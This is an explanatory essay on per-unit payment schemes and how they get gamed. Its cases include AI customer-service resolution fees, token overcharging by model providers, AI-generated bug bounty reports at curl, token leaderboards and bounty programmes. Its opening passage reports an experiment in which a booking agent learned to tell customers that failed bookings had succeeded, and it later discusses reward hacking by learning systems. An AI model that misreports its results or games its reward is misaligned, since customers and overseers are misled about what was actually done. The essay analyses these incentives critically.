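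False answers that convince the customer are the hardest case. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the booking agent learned to tell customers that a failed booking had succeeded. A customer who believed it may well type "thanks", which would count as a confirmed resolution under rules like Fin's. The charge would stand unless the customer discovered the truth and returned to the same conversation. Nothing suggests that Fin behaves this way, but a vendor that trained an agent to maximise resolutions would risk teaching it to do so.

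Intercom used to charge only for resolutions, including "soft" ones, where the customer stopped replying. It now also charges when Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a handover to a person. Intercom explains that some businesses need a person involved to meet legal requirements. The change also improves the incentive in these cases, because Intercom no longer loses its fee when Fin involves a person.

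But it makes the charge depend on where the handover instruction is written. The business pays if Fin hands a customer over because of an instruction inside a procedure, but not if Fin does so because of the business's general escalation rules. The business therefore has a reason to move the instruction from the procedure to the general rules, which would lower its bill and the vendor's revenue, although the customer would see no difference.

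Payment per resolution still has an advantage over payment per attempt, because Intercom bears the cost when a customer explicitly asks for more help. The only failures the business pays for are silent ones. How serious this is depends on how many there are, and the pricing rules don't include that number.

### Why would a provider report too many tokens?

Most companies that sell access to language models charge by the *token*, a piece of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Only the provider sees how the model produced an answer. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) investigates what a dishonest provider could gain from this.

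The same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. In one example, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". A user who pays per token would then be charged twice as much for the same word.

Let r be the price of a token and c the cost of generating one. If the model generates n tokens and the provider reports m, its profit is

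rm − cn,

less any cost of working out what to report. Each invented token adds r to the profit and nothing to the cost of generation. Since the user can't see n, this is an almost pure case of faking.

Competition may strengthen the temptation. If a provider advertises a price per token 20 per cent below its rival's and reports 25 per cent more tokens, it earns the same amount for each answer but looks cheaper, so it attracts more customers.

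One possible remedy is to make providers reveal how likely the model was to choose each token. Many systems choose only from the most likely tokens, whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95 per cent. If a provider reported a token outside that group, a user could challenge the bill. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest way to split a given output into tokens that would pass this check is computationally hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every case.

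A dishonest provider can still overcharge without finding the longest version. The researchers wrote a simple program that looks for a somewhat longer one and reports the truth if the result wouldn't pass. They tested it on answers to 600 questions. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, the program could add up to 11.2 per cent to the bill when the threshold was 99 per cent. At a threshold of 95 per cent the overcharge was at most 1.8 per cent, and at 90 per cent it was 0.28 per cent. For a wide range of profit margins, the extra revenue more than covered the cost of running the program.

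The highest figure needs favourable conditions, since the program worked when the model chose its words more randomly than usual, as it might for creative writing. Disclosure therefore seems to limit this kind of fraud quite well in many cases. Fraud is a greater worry when providers disclose nothing. Owners of private models may prefer this, because revealing these probabilities could help competitors copy their models.

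The researchers did not find any provider overcharging in this way. A provider that did would break its contract and might ruin its reputation. But they argue that companies in other industries have taken such risks when customers couldn't check what they were buying, as when carmakers falsified emissions data, and that smaller providers have less reputation to lose. These arguments support removing the temptation, though they don't show that fraud is common.

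### Would charging by the character help?

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead of by the token, since users can count characters. They prove that this is the only kind of solution if the bill is a sum of prices for individual tokens. A provider has no reason to misreport how it split a text into tokens only if every possible split costs the user the same amount. Since one possible split makes each character its own token, the price of "Dam" must equal the combined price of "D", "a" and "m", and the same goes for every other token. If all characters cost the same, the bill depends only on the length of the text.

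A provider could switch from charging per token to charging per character without changing its average profit. It would multiply its price per token by the average number of tokens per character in its answers. For example, if it charged $10 per million tokens and its answers averaged four characters per token, its new price would be $2.50 per million characters.

A provider's profit on individual answers would vary, because its costs would still depend on tokens. In a simulation of the change with the small Llama model and an original margin of 20 per cent, the provider still made money on 92.4 per cent of answers. The rest had unusually few characters per token, and many were in languages other than English. Providers would have a useful incentive to develop more efficient ways of dividing text into tokens. But they might also be less willing to serve speakers of those languages, or charge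 them more.

Charging by the character stops a provider from billing for made-up tokens, but not from making its model wordier. If the model uses 800 characters when 400 would do, the provider earns twice as much, roughly as it would have under per-token pricing. An audit would find nothing wrong because the model did write every character. Producing unnecessary text may be harder to stop than faking tokens, because users sometimes want a long answer.

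The proposal also depends on users being able to see what they pay for. Many newer models write long chains of reasoning before answering, and providers may charge for that text while keeping it hidden. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite separate work on detecting providers that pad this hidden text. Users can't count hidden characters, so for this part of the bill they would need an independent audit or a fixed price for the answer.

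## What happens to bounties and targets when AI makes the unit cheap?

Several well-known *bug bounties*, in which software developers pay for reports of security flaws, closed in 2025 and 2026 as AI made plausible reports almost effortless to write. They closed even though developers can read each report and refuse to pay if it is wrong. That seems to protect them better than a business that pays for a silent customer or an invented token, which may never find out that it got nothing.

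### Why paying only for valid reports doesn't stop a flood

Suppose a report costs c to write, the developers accept it with probability p, and an accepted report earns b. Someone who only wants money gains by submitting it whenever

p × b > c.

If one report in 20 earns a $500 bounty and the rest earn nothing, a report is worth $25 on average. That is too little for a researcher who spends two days studying the code, but someone who asks a chatbot for a flaw and forwards the answer still makes a profit.

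The cost of reading the report doesn't appear in this condition, because someone else bears it. Turso, a database company that ended its bounty in May 2026, complained that a bad report takes "perhaps a minute" to generate and hours to read, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each security report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. The team therefore spends 10 to 80 hours for each real flaw if 15 per cent of reports are genuine, and 30 to 240 hours if 5 per cent are.

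In the earlier model of audits and fines, easily produced units caused harm by getting past the auditor. The curl team caught the bad reports but was still harmed, because it had to do the auditing and the people it caught faced almost no penalty. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation after a bad report, but a banned user can open a new account the following week.

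A careless submitter's chance of success is probably well below 5 per cent, since the average includes skilled researchers. But even a 0.5 per cent chance of a $500 bounty is worth $2.50 on average, which is good pay for a minute's work. The curl project offered up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, so even a one-in-400 chance of the full amount was worth $25. In a talk that Brockmeier (2026) describes in *Open source security in spite of AI*, Stenberg called this prize the "pipe dream" that led people to label every report critical. None of the 73 flaws the team had confirmed by late 2024 was critical.

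People also act on what they believe p to be. Stenberg thinks many submitters sincerely wanted to help and trusted what the chatbot told them. Such a person may think p is close to 1, and might learn otherwise only by losing money on a few rejected reports.

Scanning in bulk makes the imbalance much larger. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote an example from Contrast Security, a software security company. An AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check. A $500 bounty would cover the cost of producing the findings if more than about one in 5,600 were accepted. Contrast Security has a reason to choose a striking example, but even if the scan had cost ten times as much, checking a finding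 would still cost about 40 times as much as producing it.

Lowering the bounty therefore does little by itself. GitHub, which hosts software projects, cut its public payments by at least half from 27 July 2026, according to *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (The Hacker News, 2026). If a $500 bounty were halved, findings that cost 9 cents each would still break even if only one in 2,800 earned the bounty. The cut would also halve the reward for someone who had spent a week on a real flaw.

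### The curl project before and after its bounty

The curl project ran its bug bounty from April 2019 to 31 January 2026. In that time, it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and researchers earned more than $100,000, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The table shows how the flow of reports changed.

| Period | Bounty | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
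| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | About 7 a month | 15.4% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| September 2025 | Yes | 3 to 4 a week | Not given |
| April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The figures for September 2025 come from Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and those for April 2026 from his post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

In the first five and a half years, 65.3 per cent of reports identified neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug, but the team could usually dismiss these in a few minutes. AI made bad reports longer and more convincing. One from May 2025 described an attack on curl in detail and included a log from a debugging tool, but the log was fake and the function supposedly at fault did not exist.

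The rate of genuine reports hardly changed. The team had confirmed 73 vulnerabilities by late 2024, 81 by July 2025 and 87 by the end of January 2026, which is slightly more than one a month before the flood and slightly less than one a month during it. Stenberg suggested that researchers might already have found the easy flaws, but this can't explain much of the fall in the confirmed share, which came mainly from the extra bad reports.

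When curl stopped paying bounties, it also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty. By April, Stenberg wrote that "slop", his word for worthless AI-generated reports, was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, but most were high quality.

### Did ending the payments get rid of the bad reports?

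Stenberg had hoped that people would stop sending invented flaws once the reward ended, and they did. But AI tools were improving at the same time and the reporting channel had changed twice, so comparing the months before and after can't isolate the effect of removing the reward.

Curl's move to GitHub may explain a lull in reports in February. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 12 February 2026 noted that reports had become less frequent, but that some slop had already reached the new inbox. He later wondered in *curl security moves again* (2026) whether people hadn't found out where to send their reports. If the move had been keeping bad reports away, they should have come back when curl returned to HackerOne. Reports then arrived faster than ever, but most were accurate.

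Better tools are a more likely explanation for this improvement than curl's decision to remove its bounty. Removing a bounty can discourage people from reporting invented flaws, but it doesn't help anyone find real ones. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. This was an informal poll on social media, and people who had noticed nothing had less reason to answer. Still, curl's decision is unlikely to have caused an improvement that so many other projects shared.

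The doubling in volume after the bounty ended also shows that people didn't need money to send reports. Stenberg had thought this might happen, and four days after the payments stopped he posted that early data suggested the change "may not make much difference". An audience member at his talk described a 600 per cent increase in reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

The strongest evidence that money mattered comes from organisations that kept paying. Turso was still complaining about slop in May 2026, after it had mostly disappeared at curl. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google attributed the decision to "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions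 force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The programme had paid $100 to $31,337 per report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and has promised an update in early 2027.

Google's submitters could use the same improved tools as curl's, so if those tools had been enough to end the slop, Google should have seen less of it too. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that Google had already begun to require better proof in March, which apparently did not solve the problem either. The comparison is rough, though, because Google may count a report as invalid when it describes a real bug that does not threaten security, while Stenberg would call the same report accurate.

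Curl's reports rose sharply in the year before its bounty ended. Over the same period, according to figures HackerOne gave curl, the number of reports stayed flat or fell slightly at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Their submitters had access to the same chatbots, so bounties and chatbots together don't always cause a surge in reports. Stenberg suspects that the money was a large part of curl's problem, but says he doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

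Node.js may have been affected only later. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes how the project received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its team could handle, and saw a significant increase in low-quality ones. The project responded by requiring most reporters to have a good record on HackerOne.

Both causes probably contributed. Money likely attracted some of the people who sent invented flaws, while better tools made the remaining reports accurate and kept their number growing. We can't tell how much of the improvement each caused. To find out, HackerOne would have had to stop payments at some randomly chosen projects and continue them at others.

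### When the reports are true

Even an accurate report, easily produced with AI, can have little value if fixing the flaw protects nobody. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how AI models try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Often no real application would use the combination, or the fault would appear every time and a programmer would notice it at once. These reports take longer to assess than obvious nonsense.

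The curl team could not keep up, and it stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with paid support, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях*. In late October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026. Before 2025, it had received fewer than that in an average month.

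Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, which Stenberg called unfortunate but saw no way to avoid. Because of that risk, the team still handles more serious flaws in private.

Some readers told him to ignore reports written with AI. He answered in *ignore the slop* (2026) that some of them describe real vulnerabilities, and that ignoring a flaw because a machine found it doesn't make users safer. False reports are harder to deal with because some of the other reports matter.

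A test in November 2026 shows how hard it is for AI to tell an important flaw from a trivial one. The curl project had joined a free service in which Anthropic scans open-source software for vulnerabilities, and the first scan reported 45. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

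No one earned a bounty for these findings, so the scanner's tendency to report bugs as vulnerabilities can't be due to money. The 11 per cent confirmed share is not directly comparable with April's 15 or 16 per cent, because the team had since become stricter about what counted as a low-severity vulnerability. That is a reasonable response to so many trivial cases, but it makes the confirmed share harder to use as a measure of quality.

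Earlier in the year, on 27 March, HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid for reports of flaws in open-source software since 2013 and had funded curl's bounties for years (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne explained that AI was speeding up discovery, and that the balance between findings and projects' capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". Unlike Google's complaint, this one would apply even if every finding were correct.

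The fund already paid only after a project had confirmed a flaw, fixed it and published the details. This protected the donors' money but not the volunteers' time, because volunteers had to read every report before the fund could know which ones deserved payment. The fund gave 80 per cent of each reward to the finder and 20 per cent to the project, so finding a flaw earned four times as much as fixing it. That split may have made sense when finding flaws took rare skill and weeks of work. As AI made finding them easier, most of the money was still going to work that was no longer scarce.

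The pause also affected projects that had not asked for it. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that Node had to stop paying bounties because it had no money of its own for rewards. Node still accepts reports, but it no longer pays even skilled researchers for the flaws they find.

### Ranking employees by how much AI they use

Someone who uses AI to write a bug bounty report risks wasting a minute of their own time, while employees ranked by their AI use spend tokens that their employer pays for.

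In 2026, Meta and Amazon had internal leaderboards that ranked staff by how many AI tokens they used. The Information reported in April that an employee had built Meta's, and that some colleagues left AI agents running for hours to raise their rank. The Financial Times reported in May that some Amazon staff were giving agents unnecessary work to increase their totals. Amazon had told employees it would not use the figures to judge their performance, but some believed managers were looking at the figures anyway.

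This is manufacturing, and it takes very little effort. Suppose an engineer normally uses 2 million tokens a day. If she sets an agent to reread and summarise a large codebase 200 times overnight, using 1 million tokens each time, she will be 100 days ahead of a colleague who works as she used to. At $1 per million tokens, the company would pay $200 for summaries that nobody will read.

The companies gave different reasons for withdrawing the leaderboards. Meta's came down within days of the press report, with a notice that people had shared its data outside the company. That notice isn't evidence that Meta thought the ranking had encouraged waste. At Amazon, a senior executive told staff not to use AI just for the sake of using it, which is much closer to admitting that it had. Neither company has shown how many people inflated their totals, and a few enthusiasts at the top of a list could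 make the practice look more common than it was.

There is a good argument for counting use early on, when almost any use may be worth encouraging. People often avoid a new tool because learning it takes time and the first results are poor. An employee who runs a few pointless tasks to improve her score may discover something the tool does well, and a manager can't easily measure that kind of learning.

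But this argument supports counting how many people have tried the tool, not how many tokens each person has used. Someone new to AI agents may learn a lot in the first hour, while someone who already uses one all day learns nothing from leaving it on overnight, yet a ranking by tokens rewards the second person most. The defence would be stronger if a company showed that people who took up the tools because of a leaderboard kept using them for real work after it was gone. Neither Meta nor Amazon has published evidence of this.

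### Tokens for software packages

In 2025, people seeking cryptocurrency tokens flooded npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, with packages. The tea protocol promised these tokens to open-source developers, with larger rewards for packages that other packages relied on. Its goal was to support people whose unpaid work many programs use. But anyone can publish a package on npm for free, then write a second one that lists the first as a dependency.

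Amazon's security researchers reported in November 2025 that they had found more than 150,000 packages connected with attempts to farm these tokens. Sonatype, a software security company, had reported about 15,000 in an earlier wave in April 2024. Many of the packages contained a file linking them to a cryptocurrency wallet, so that the rewards would go to whoever published them. Another researcher, Paul McCarty, described a group of packages named after Indonesian dishes and first names that came with a script that could publish a new one every few seconds.

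Farmers got around the obvious safeguard by making their packages depend on one another. The safeguard was to reward only packages that others use, because a payment for each package would clearly attract junk. But one person can publish both a package and its users, which makes a dependency as easy to produce as a package. A farmer with ten packages that each list the other nine creates 90 dependencies, and one with a hundred that each list all the others creates 9,900.

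A short script can copy a template and change the name, so none of this required generative AI. The packages generally didn't steal passwords or damage computers, which helps explain why security tools that look for harmful code had missed so many of them. But they cluttered the library, used its storage and bandwidth, and could pull in dozens of other junk packages when someone installed one by mistake. The researchers' counts show how easy it was to produce packages, but not how much money the farmers made.

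## Which per-unit payments work, and why?

The people who flooded npm with packages needed only a short script to produce each one. Per-unit payments have worked better where every way of producing a unit takes real effort, or where recipients who take shortcuts suffer the consequences themselves.

### Car windows at Safelite

Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, used to pay its installers by the hour. In 1994 and 1995 it gradually switched to paying them per window, about $20 on average. Installers who earned less than about $11 an hour this way over a week received that hourly rate instead. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) uses company records to compare the output of 3,707 installers under the two systems.

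Average output rose from 2.69 to 3.23 windows per eight-hour day. Storms and traffic affect how much glass breaks, so Lazear adjusted for the month and year and estimated a gain of 36 per cent. Individual workers installed about 20 per cent more than before. The rest of the gain came from changes in the workforce, partly because fast workers became less likely to leave. The published version, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), reports a total gain of 44 per cent. The two estimates probably differ mostly because the 36 per cent is a logarithmic figure, 0.36, which corresponds to a rise of about 43 per cent.

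Safelite didn't choose at random who switched first, and new managers had arrived shortly before the change. But Lazear compared the same people before and after they switched. Their output kept growing during their first year on the new system, whereas a boost from novelty would have faded.

The obvious way for a Safelite installer to fit more windows was to fit them carelessly. Bad fitting usually shows quickly, because the glass breaks, and Safelite's computers recorded who had installed it. That installer had to fit a new window in his own time and pay for the glass before he got any more paid jobs. Suppose rushing saves him half an hour, worth $5.50 at the guaranteed wage, but makes a break 10 percentage points more likely. If the glass costs $100, rushing costs him an average of $10 in glass, plus the time he spends on repairs.

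This works because faults appear soon and can be clearly traced to one person. It would work badly for a surgeon whose mistakes show up ten years later, or for a programmer whose code fails only in combination with someone else's. Lazear concluded that the method of payment matters, not that piece rates are always good.

### Teachers who photographed their classes

Seva Mandir, a charity in Rajasthan, India, ran village schools with a single teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher stayed away. In August 2003 teachers were absent 44 per cent of the time. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports that the charity then gave cameras to teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools and kept 56 others for comparison.

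A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Tape and a seal protected the camera's clock. Each month, teachers received 500 rupees for up to ten days and 50 rupees for each further day, while teachers at the comparison schools received a flat 1,000 rupees.

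Over the next 30 months, absence averaged 21 per cent at the schools with cameras and 42 per cent at the others. These figures come from unannounced visits that didn't affect pay, so teachers couldn't have improved them by staging photographs. After a year, pupils at the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, a modest gain.

A teacher could have taken the first photograph, gone home and come back for the second, but she would still have had to gather eight children twice and stay near the village all day. For most teachers, the main drawback of working was probably that they couldn't be somewhere else, and faking a day would have limited them almost as much as working it. When schools were open during the visits, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as teachers without them. Attendance pay therefore didn't lead teachers to neglect their lessons, although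 Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that it could.

The employer also has to be willing to apply the rule. These teachers had short contracts, and many qualified people wanted their jobs. Duflo and her colleagues point out that regular government teachers in many countries are powerful enough to resist stricter attendance rules.

### Nutria tails in Louisiana

Louisiana has paid for nutria tails for more than twenty years, apparently without repeating Hanoi's failure. Nutria are large South American rodents that escaped from fur farms in the 1930s. They eat the roots of marsh plants, and the bare soil can wash away, leaving open water. Trappers killed more than a million a year while the pelts sold well. After the fur market collapsed, the annual kill fell below 30,000 and damage to the marshes spread.

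Since the winter of 2002–03, the state has paid registered hunters for each nutria tail. *Nutria Harvest and Distribution 2024-2025* (Manuel, 2025) lists the number of tails and the estimated area of damaged marsh for every season. The table shows some of these figures.

| Season | Payment per tail | Tails | Damaged acres the following spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | None | 24,683 | 79,444 |
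| 2002–03 | $4 | 308,160 | 82,080 |
| 2009–10 | $5 | 445,963 | 8,475 |
| 2013–14 | $5 | 388,264 | 4,181 |
| 2017–18 | $5 | 170,471 | 16,424 |
| 2021–22 | $6 | 203,824 | 4,682 |
| 2024–25 | $6 | 357,015 | 3,854 |

The number of animals killed rose more than twelvefold in the first season, so most of the money paid for animals that hunters would otherwise have left alive. Damage has fallen by about 95 per cent since 2002. When hunters brought in unusually few tails in 2017–18, damage nearly tripled within a year.

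The bounty very likely helped, but how much of the improvement it caused is less certain. There is no similar coast without a bounty for comparison. Damage had already fallen by 23 per cent between 1999 and 2002, before the payments began, and it also fell in 2022 after a poor season for hunters.

Louisiana tracks the damage without relying on hunters' reports. Each spring, two observers survey the marshes by helicopter along 155 lines, landing wherever they find damage, so hunters can't change the result by handing in more tails. Officials in Hanoi had no comparable survey.

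Breeding nutria for Louisiana's $6 bounty makes little sense while the marshes are full of wild ones, because a hunter can simply shoot them, while a farmer has to feed and house each animal. The state's rules add some protection. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Coastwide Nutria Control Program* requires hunters to have a trapping licence and a landowner's signature, and to say where they killed the animals. The state accepts only whole, well-preserved tails more than seven inches long. But nobody can tell from a tail where the animal came from, so the ease of hunting is probably the better safeguard. That safeguard will weaken if the bounty succeeds, because hunting takes longer as nutria become scarce, while breeding them still costs the same.

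In February 2023, Louisiana agents arrested a man in the programme after he posted a video that allegedly showed him using Hanoi's other trick, cutting off a nutria's tail and releasing the animal alive. The Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Agents Arrest Man for Wildlife Violations in St. Mary Parish* (2023) lists a fine of at least $5,000 for aggravated cruelty to animals. With that fine and a $6 payment, the audit model's formula implies that catching about one such tail in 830 would make the practice unprofitable. But inspectors at a collection station can't tell whether the animal died, and the agents learned about this case only because of the video. Manuel (2026), in *Coastwide Nutria Control Program*, lists "difficult to manage fraud" among the drawbacks of the bounty.

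A tail also earns the same amount wherever the hunter got it. In 2025, 93 per cent of the damage the survey found was in Terrebonne Parish, which supplied less than 10 per cent of the tails. Paying more for tails from Terrebonne would give hunters elsewhere a reason to lie about where they got theirs.

### Why the bounty on pigs failed

The pig bounty at Fort Benning also paid for tails, but hunters would probably have killed most of the pigs without it. *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities* (Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams, 2017) reports that hunters there killed an average of 939 pigs a year before the bounty. They killed 1,138 during the study. If they would have killed 939 anyway, the army spent $57,296 on about 200 extra pigs, or roughly $290 each.

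The bounty was $25 a tail at first and $40 from January 2008. The army also supplied traps and bait, and hunters spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of food waste. Ditchkoff and colleagues used automatic cameras to estimate pig numbers in two areas. Density rose from 1.52 to 3.52 pigs per square kilometre in the southern area, where hunters could use bait, and from 1.58 to 1.95 in the northern area, where they couldn't. The northern increase was small enough to be measurement error.

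This fits the researchers' view that the bait fed the pigs, but doesn't prove it. The two areas had different kinds of forest, a drought was ending, and the acorn crop was unusually large. The southern population had also been well below its level of the previous year, so some of its growth may have been a recovery.

The researchers also blamed the hunters' preference for trophy animals. Adult males made up 45 per cent of the pigs killed in the southern area. Removing them hardly slows breeding, because one male can mate with many females, but hunters were paid the same for their tails as for any others. Kilgo, Vukovich and colleagues tested traps that catch an entire family group at once, and pig density fell by 53 per cent in a year. A payer could try to reward complete groups, but it would need a way to check that trappers hadn't left a sow behind.

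### Auditors whom the factories don't choose

An audit protects a payer only if the auditor gains by telling the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire their own private auditors to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported a violation might not be hired again.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The experiment involved 473 factories, 233 of them under the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these 233 factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

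Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully and passed far fewer factories that were breaking the rules. The factories then reduced their pollution, which was the most important result.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell whether random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements mattered most. The reform also needs a central fund and a trustworthy agency to check the measurements. But the agency has to repeat only a sample of them, because an auditor who doesn't know which ones it will choose has a reason to be accurate every time.

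Better auditors mainly help against faking and relabelling. They would not have stopped the refrigerant factories from making extra waste gas, because the factories' reports were accurate. Auditing can also cost more than the unit is worth. If it took $20 of an investigator's time to find out where one nutria tail came from, checking a quarter of the tails would nearly double the cost of a $6 bounty.

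### Paying for less damage instead of more tails

A payer can avoid rewarding easily produced units by paying for reductions in the problem itself. If Louisiana paid a contractor for each acre by which the area damaged by nutria shrank, breeding nutria for their tails would earn nothing. The contractor would also have to pay for each acre by which that area grew. Otherwise it could let the marsh deteriorate one year and get paid to restore it the next, much like the robot that earned points by stepping back and forth.

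To pay for a reduction in the problem, the payer has to measure the problem before and after, and the recipient must not control the measurement. The payer also has to choose a fair baseline. A contractor who knows that next spring's survey will set the baseline has a reason to do nothing until then. An average over several earlier years is harder to manipulate, but may be out of date.

Chance then has a large effect on pay. Suppose Louisiana paid its contractor $25 for each acre by which damage fell and charged it $25 for each acre by which damage rose. When damage rose from 5,866 to 16,424 acres in 2018, the contractor would have owed about $264,000. In 2022 it would have earned about $94,000, although hunters had killed a third fewer nutria than the year before. Drought, storms and snow affect how many nutria hunters can find and how well the marsh recovers.

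Measurement error adds to the risk. The survey covers only part of the coast, so the state multiplies the observed damage by 3.75. In 2025 the observers found 1,028 acres at 22 sites. If they had missed one site of average size, the estimate would have been 175 acres lower and the contractor about $4,400 better off. A contractor who dislikes risk will want a higher price to accept such swings. For the same reason, the best rate of pay per unit in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is lower when the measure is noisy.

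This kind of payment also suits an organisation better than individual hunters. Louisiana had 225 active hunters in 2024–25. If they shared a reward for reduced damage equally, each would receive less than half a per cent of what his own work added to the reward. Each would therefore do better to stay at home and collect a share of the reward for the others' work.

Louisiana's arrangement is a reasonable compromise. Hunters earn a predictable amount for each tail, and the state uses the survey to judge whether the hunting is reducing the damage. After the damage increased, the state raised the payment to $6 for the 2019–20 season. Hunters turned in 10 per cent more tails that winter.

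### How large a deposit would stop a flood of bad reports?

A refundable deposit makes the sender of a bad report pay for it. Suppose someone submits a report that earns a bounty b with probability p, and loses a deposit D if the report turns out to be invalid. Leaving aside the cost of writing it, the report is unprofitable when

D > b × p / (1 − p).

If 5 per cent of someone's reports are valid and the bounty is $500, the deposit has to be just over $26. The table shows the deposit for other bounties and success rates.

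| Chance that a report is valid | Deposit for a $500 bounty | Deposit for a $10,000 bounty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.51 | $50 |
| 5% | $26.32 | $526 |
| 20% | $125 | $2,500 |

A deposit is better targeted than a non-refundable fee. A skilled researcher whose reports are valid 60 per cent of the time would lose about $10.50 per report on average with a deposit of $26.32, but $25 every time with a $25 fee. The deposit could also rise with the severity the sender claims, to discourage people from calling every flaw critical in the hope of a $10,000 prize.

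In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee for reports to curl. He expected it to slow the bad reports down, but thought it was a hostile way for an open project to treat people who offer help. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money, and he didn't want the trouble of handling it.

His first objection seems the strongest. Many people report flaws without expecting any reward, as curl found after it stopped paying. For them, a deposit only adds a risk of losing money for doing someone a favour. Losing one serious report could harm users far more than the deposit helps volunteers by saving them time. A deposit of $526 would also shut out many students and people in poorer countries.

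A project that kept forfeited deposits would also profit from rejecting valid reports. It could avoid this by giving the money to charity, but it would still need a way to settle disputes. Someone who trusts a chatbot's false report won't expect to lose the deposit, so the deposit can't deter him the first time, though losing it may deter him from trying again.

### When should a payer simply pay a wage?

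A fixed wage removes the reward for easily produced units but also some of the reward for real work. Safelite's installers fitted about a sixth fewer windows per day when they earned a fixed wage, and teachers on a flat salary missed 42 per cent of their working days. Employers therefore usually combine a wage with supervision or a minimum standard.

In Lazear's model, a minimum standard is a compromise because workers differ in ability. A single standard is too high for the slowest workers and too low for the fastest, who have no reason to do more than the minimum. If everyone were equally able, a company could work out the ideal output, require it and pay just enough to attract people.

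A wage makes more sense where quality is hard to see or where one person's output depends on others. Helper, Kleiner and Wang note that piece rates have been declining in manufacturing in recent decades, although economists have often recommended paying for performance. That advice may suit a job like fitting windows but not much of modern factory work. Strong piece rates can also harm workers. Adam Smith warned in 1776 that well-paid pieceworkers tended to overwork and ruin their health.

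A payer can also reduce the payment per unit, which deters some newcomers, but those who stay still earn more for their effort by producing the easy units. Curl could remove its bounty altogether because people had other reasons to report flaws, but few people would hunt nutria without a bounty, since few did before it was introduced.

### Keeping the measure secret

Payers can also withhold exactly which result will earn the money. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer modelled this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), where a worker has two tasks and only he knows which is easier for him. The worker concentrates on the easier task if the employer announces how it will reward each one, but has a reason to work on both if he doesn't know which will earn more.

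Suppose an employee has ten hours to spend on two tasks. After the work is done, the employer will toss a coin to choose one task and pay $10 for each hour's worth of results on it. If he spends all his time on one task, he earns either $100 or nothing. If he divides his time equally, he earns $50 for certain. The average is the same, so someone who dislikes risk will divide his time.

The method depends on that dislike of risk. Someone who cares only about average earnings has no reason to prefer the safe $50 and will choose whichever task is easier. The same should be true of a learning system trained to maximise its average reward. Choosing at random between two checklists gives it the same incentive as averaging the two scores, so secrecy alone wouldn't prevent reward hacking.

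The main objection to secret, randomly chosen criteria is that they're unfair. Two employees can do equally good work on different tasks, and one gets $100 while the other gets nothing because of a coin toss. Employees also reasonably want to know what their employer expects. A manager who can keep the criteria secret can change them afterwards to favour a friend, and an employee who suspects this has no way to prove it. Secrets also leak, which gives well-connected employees an advantage.

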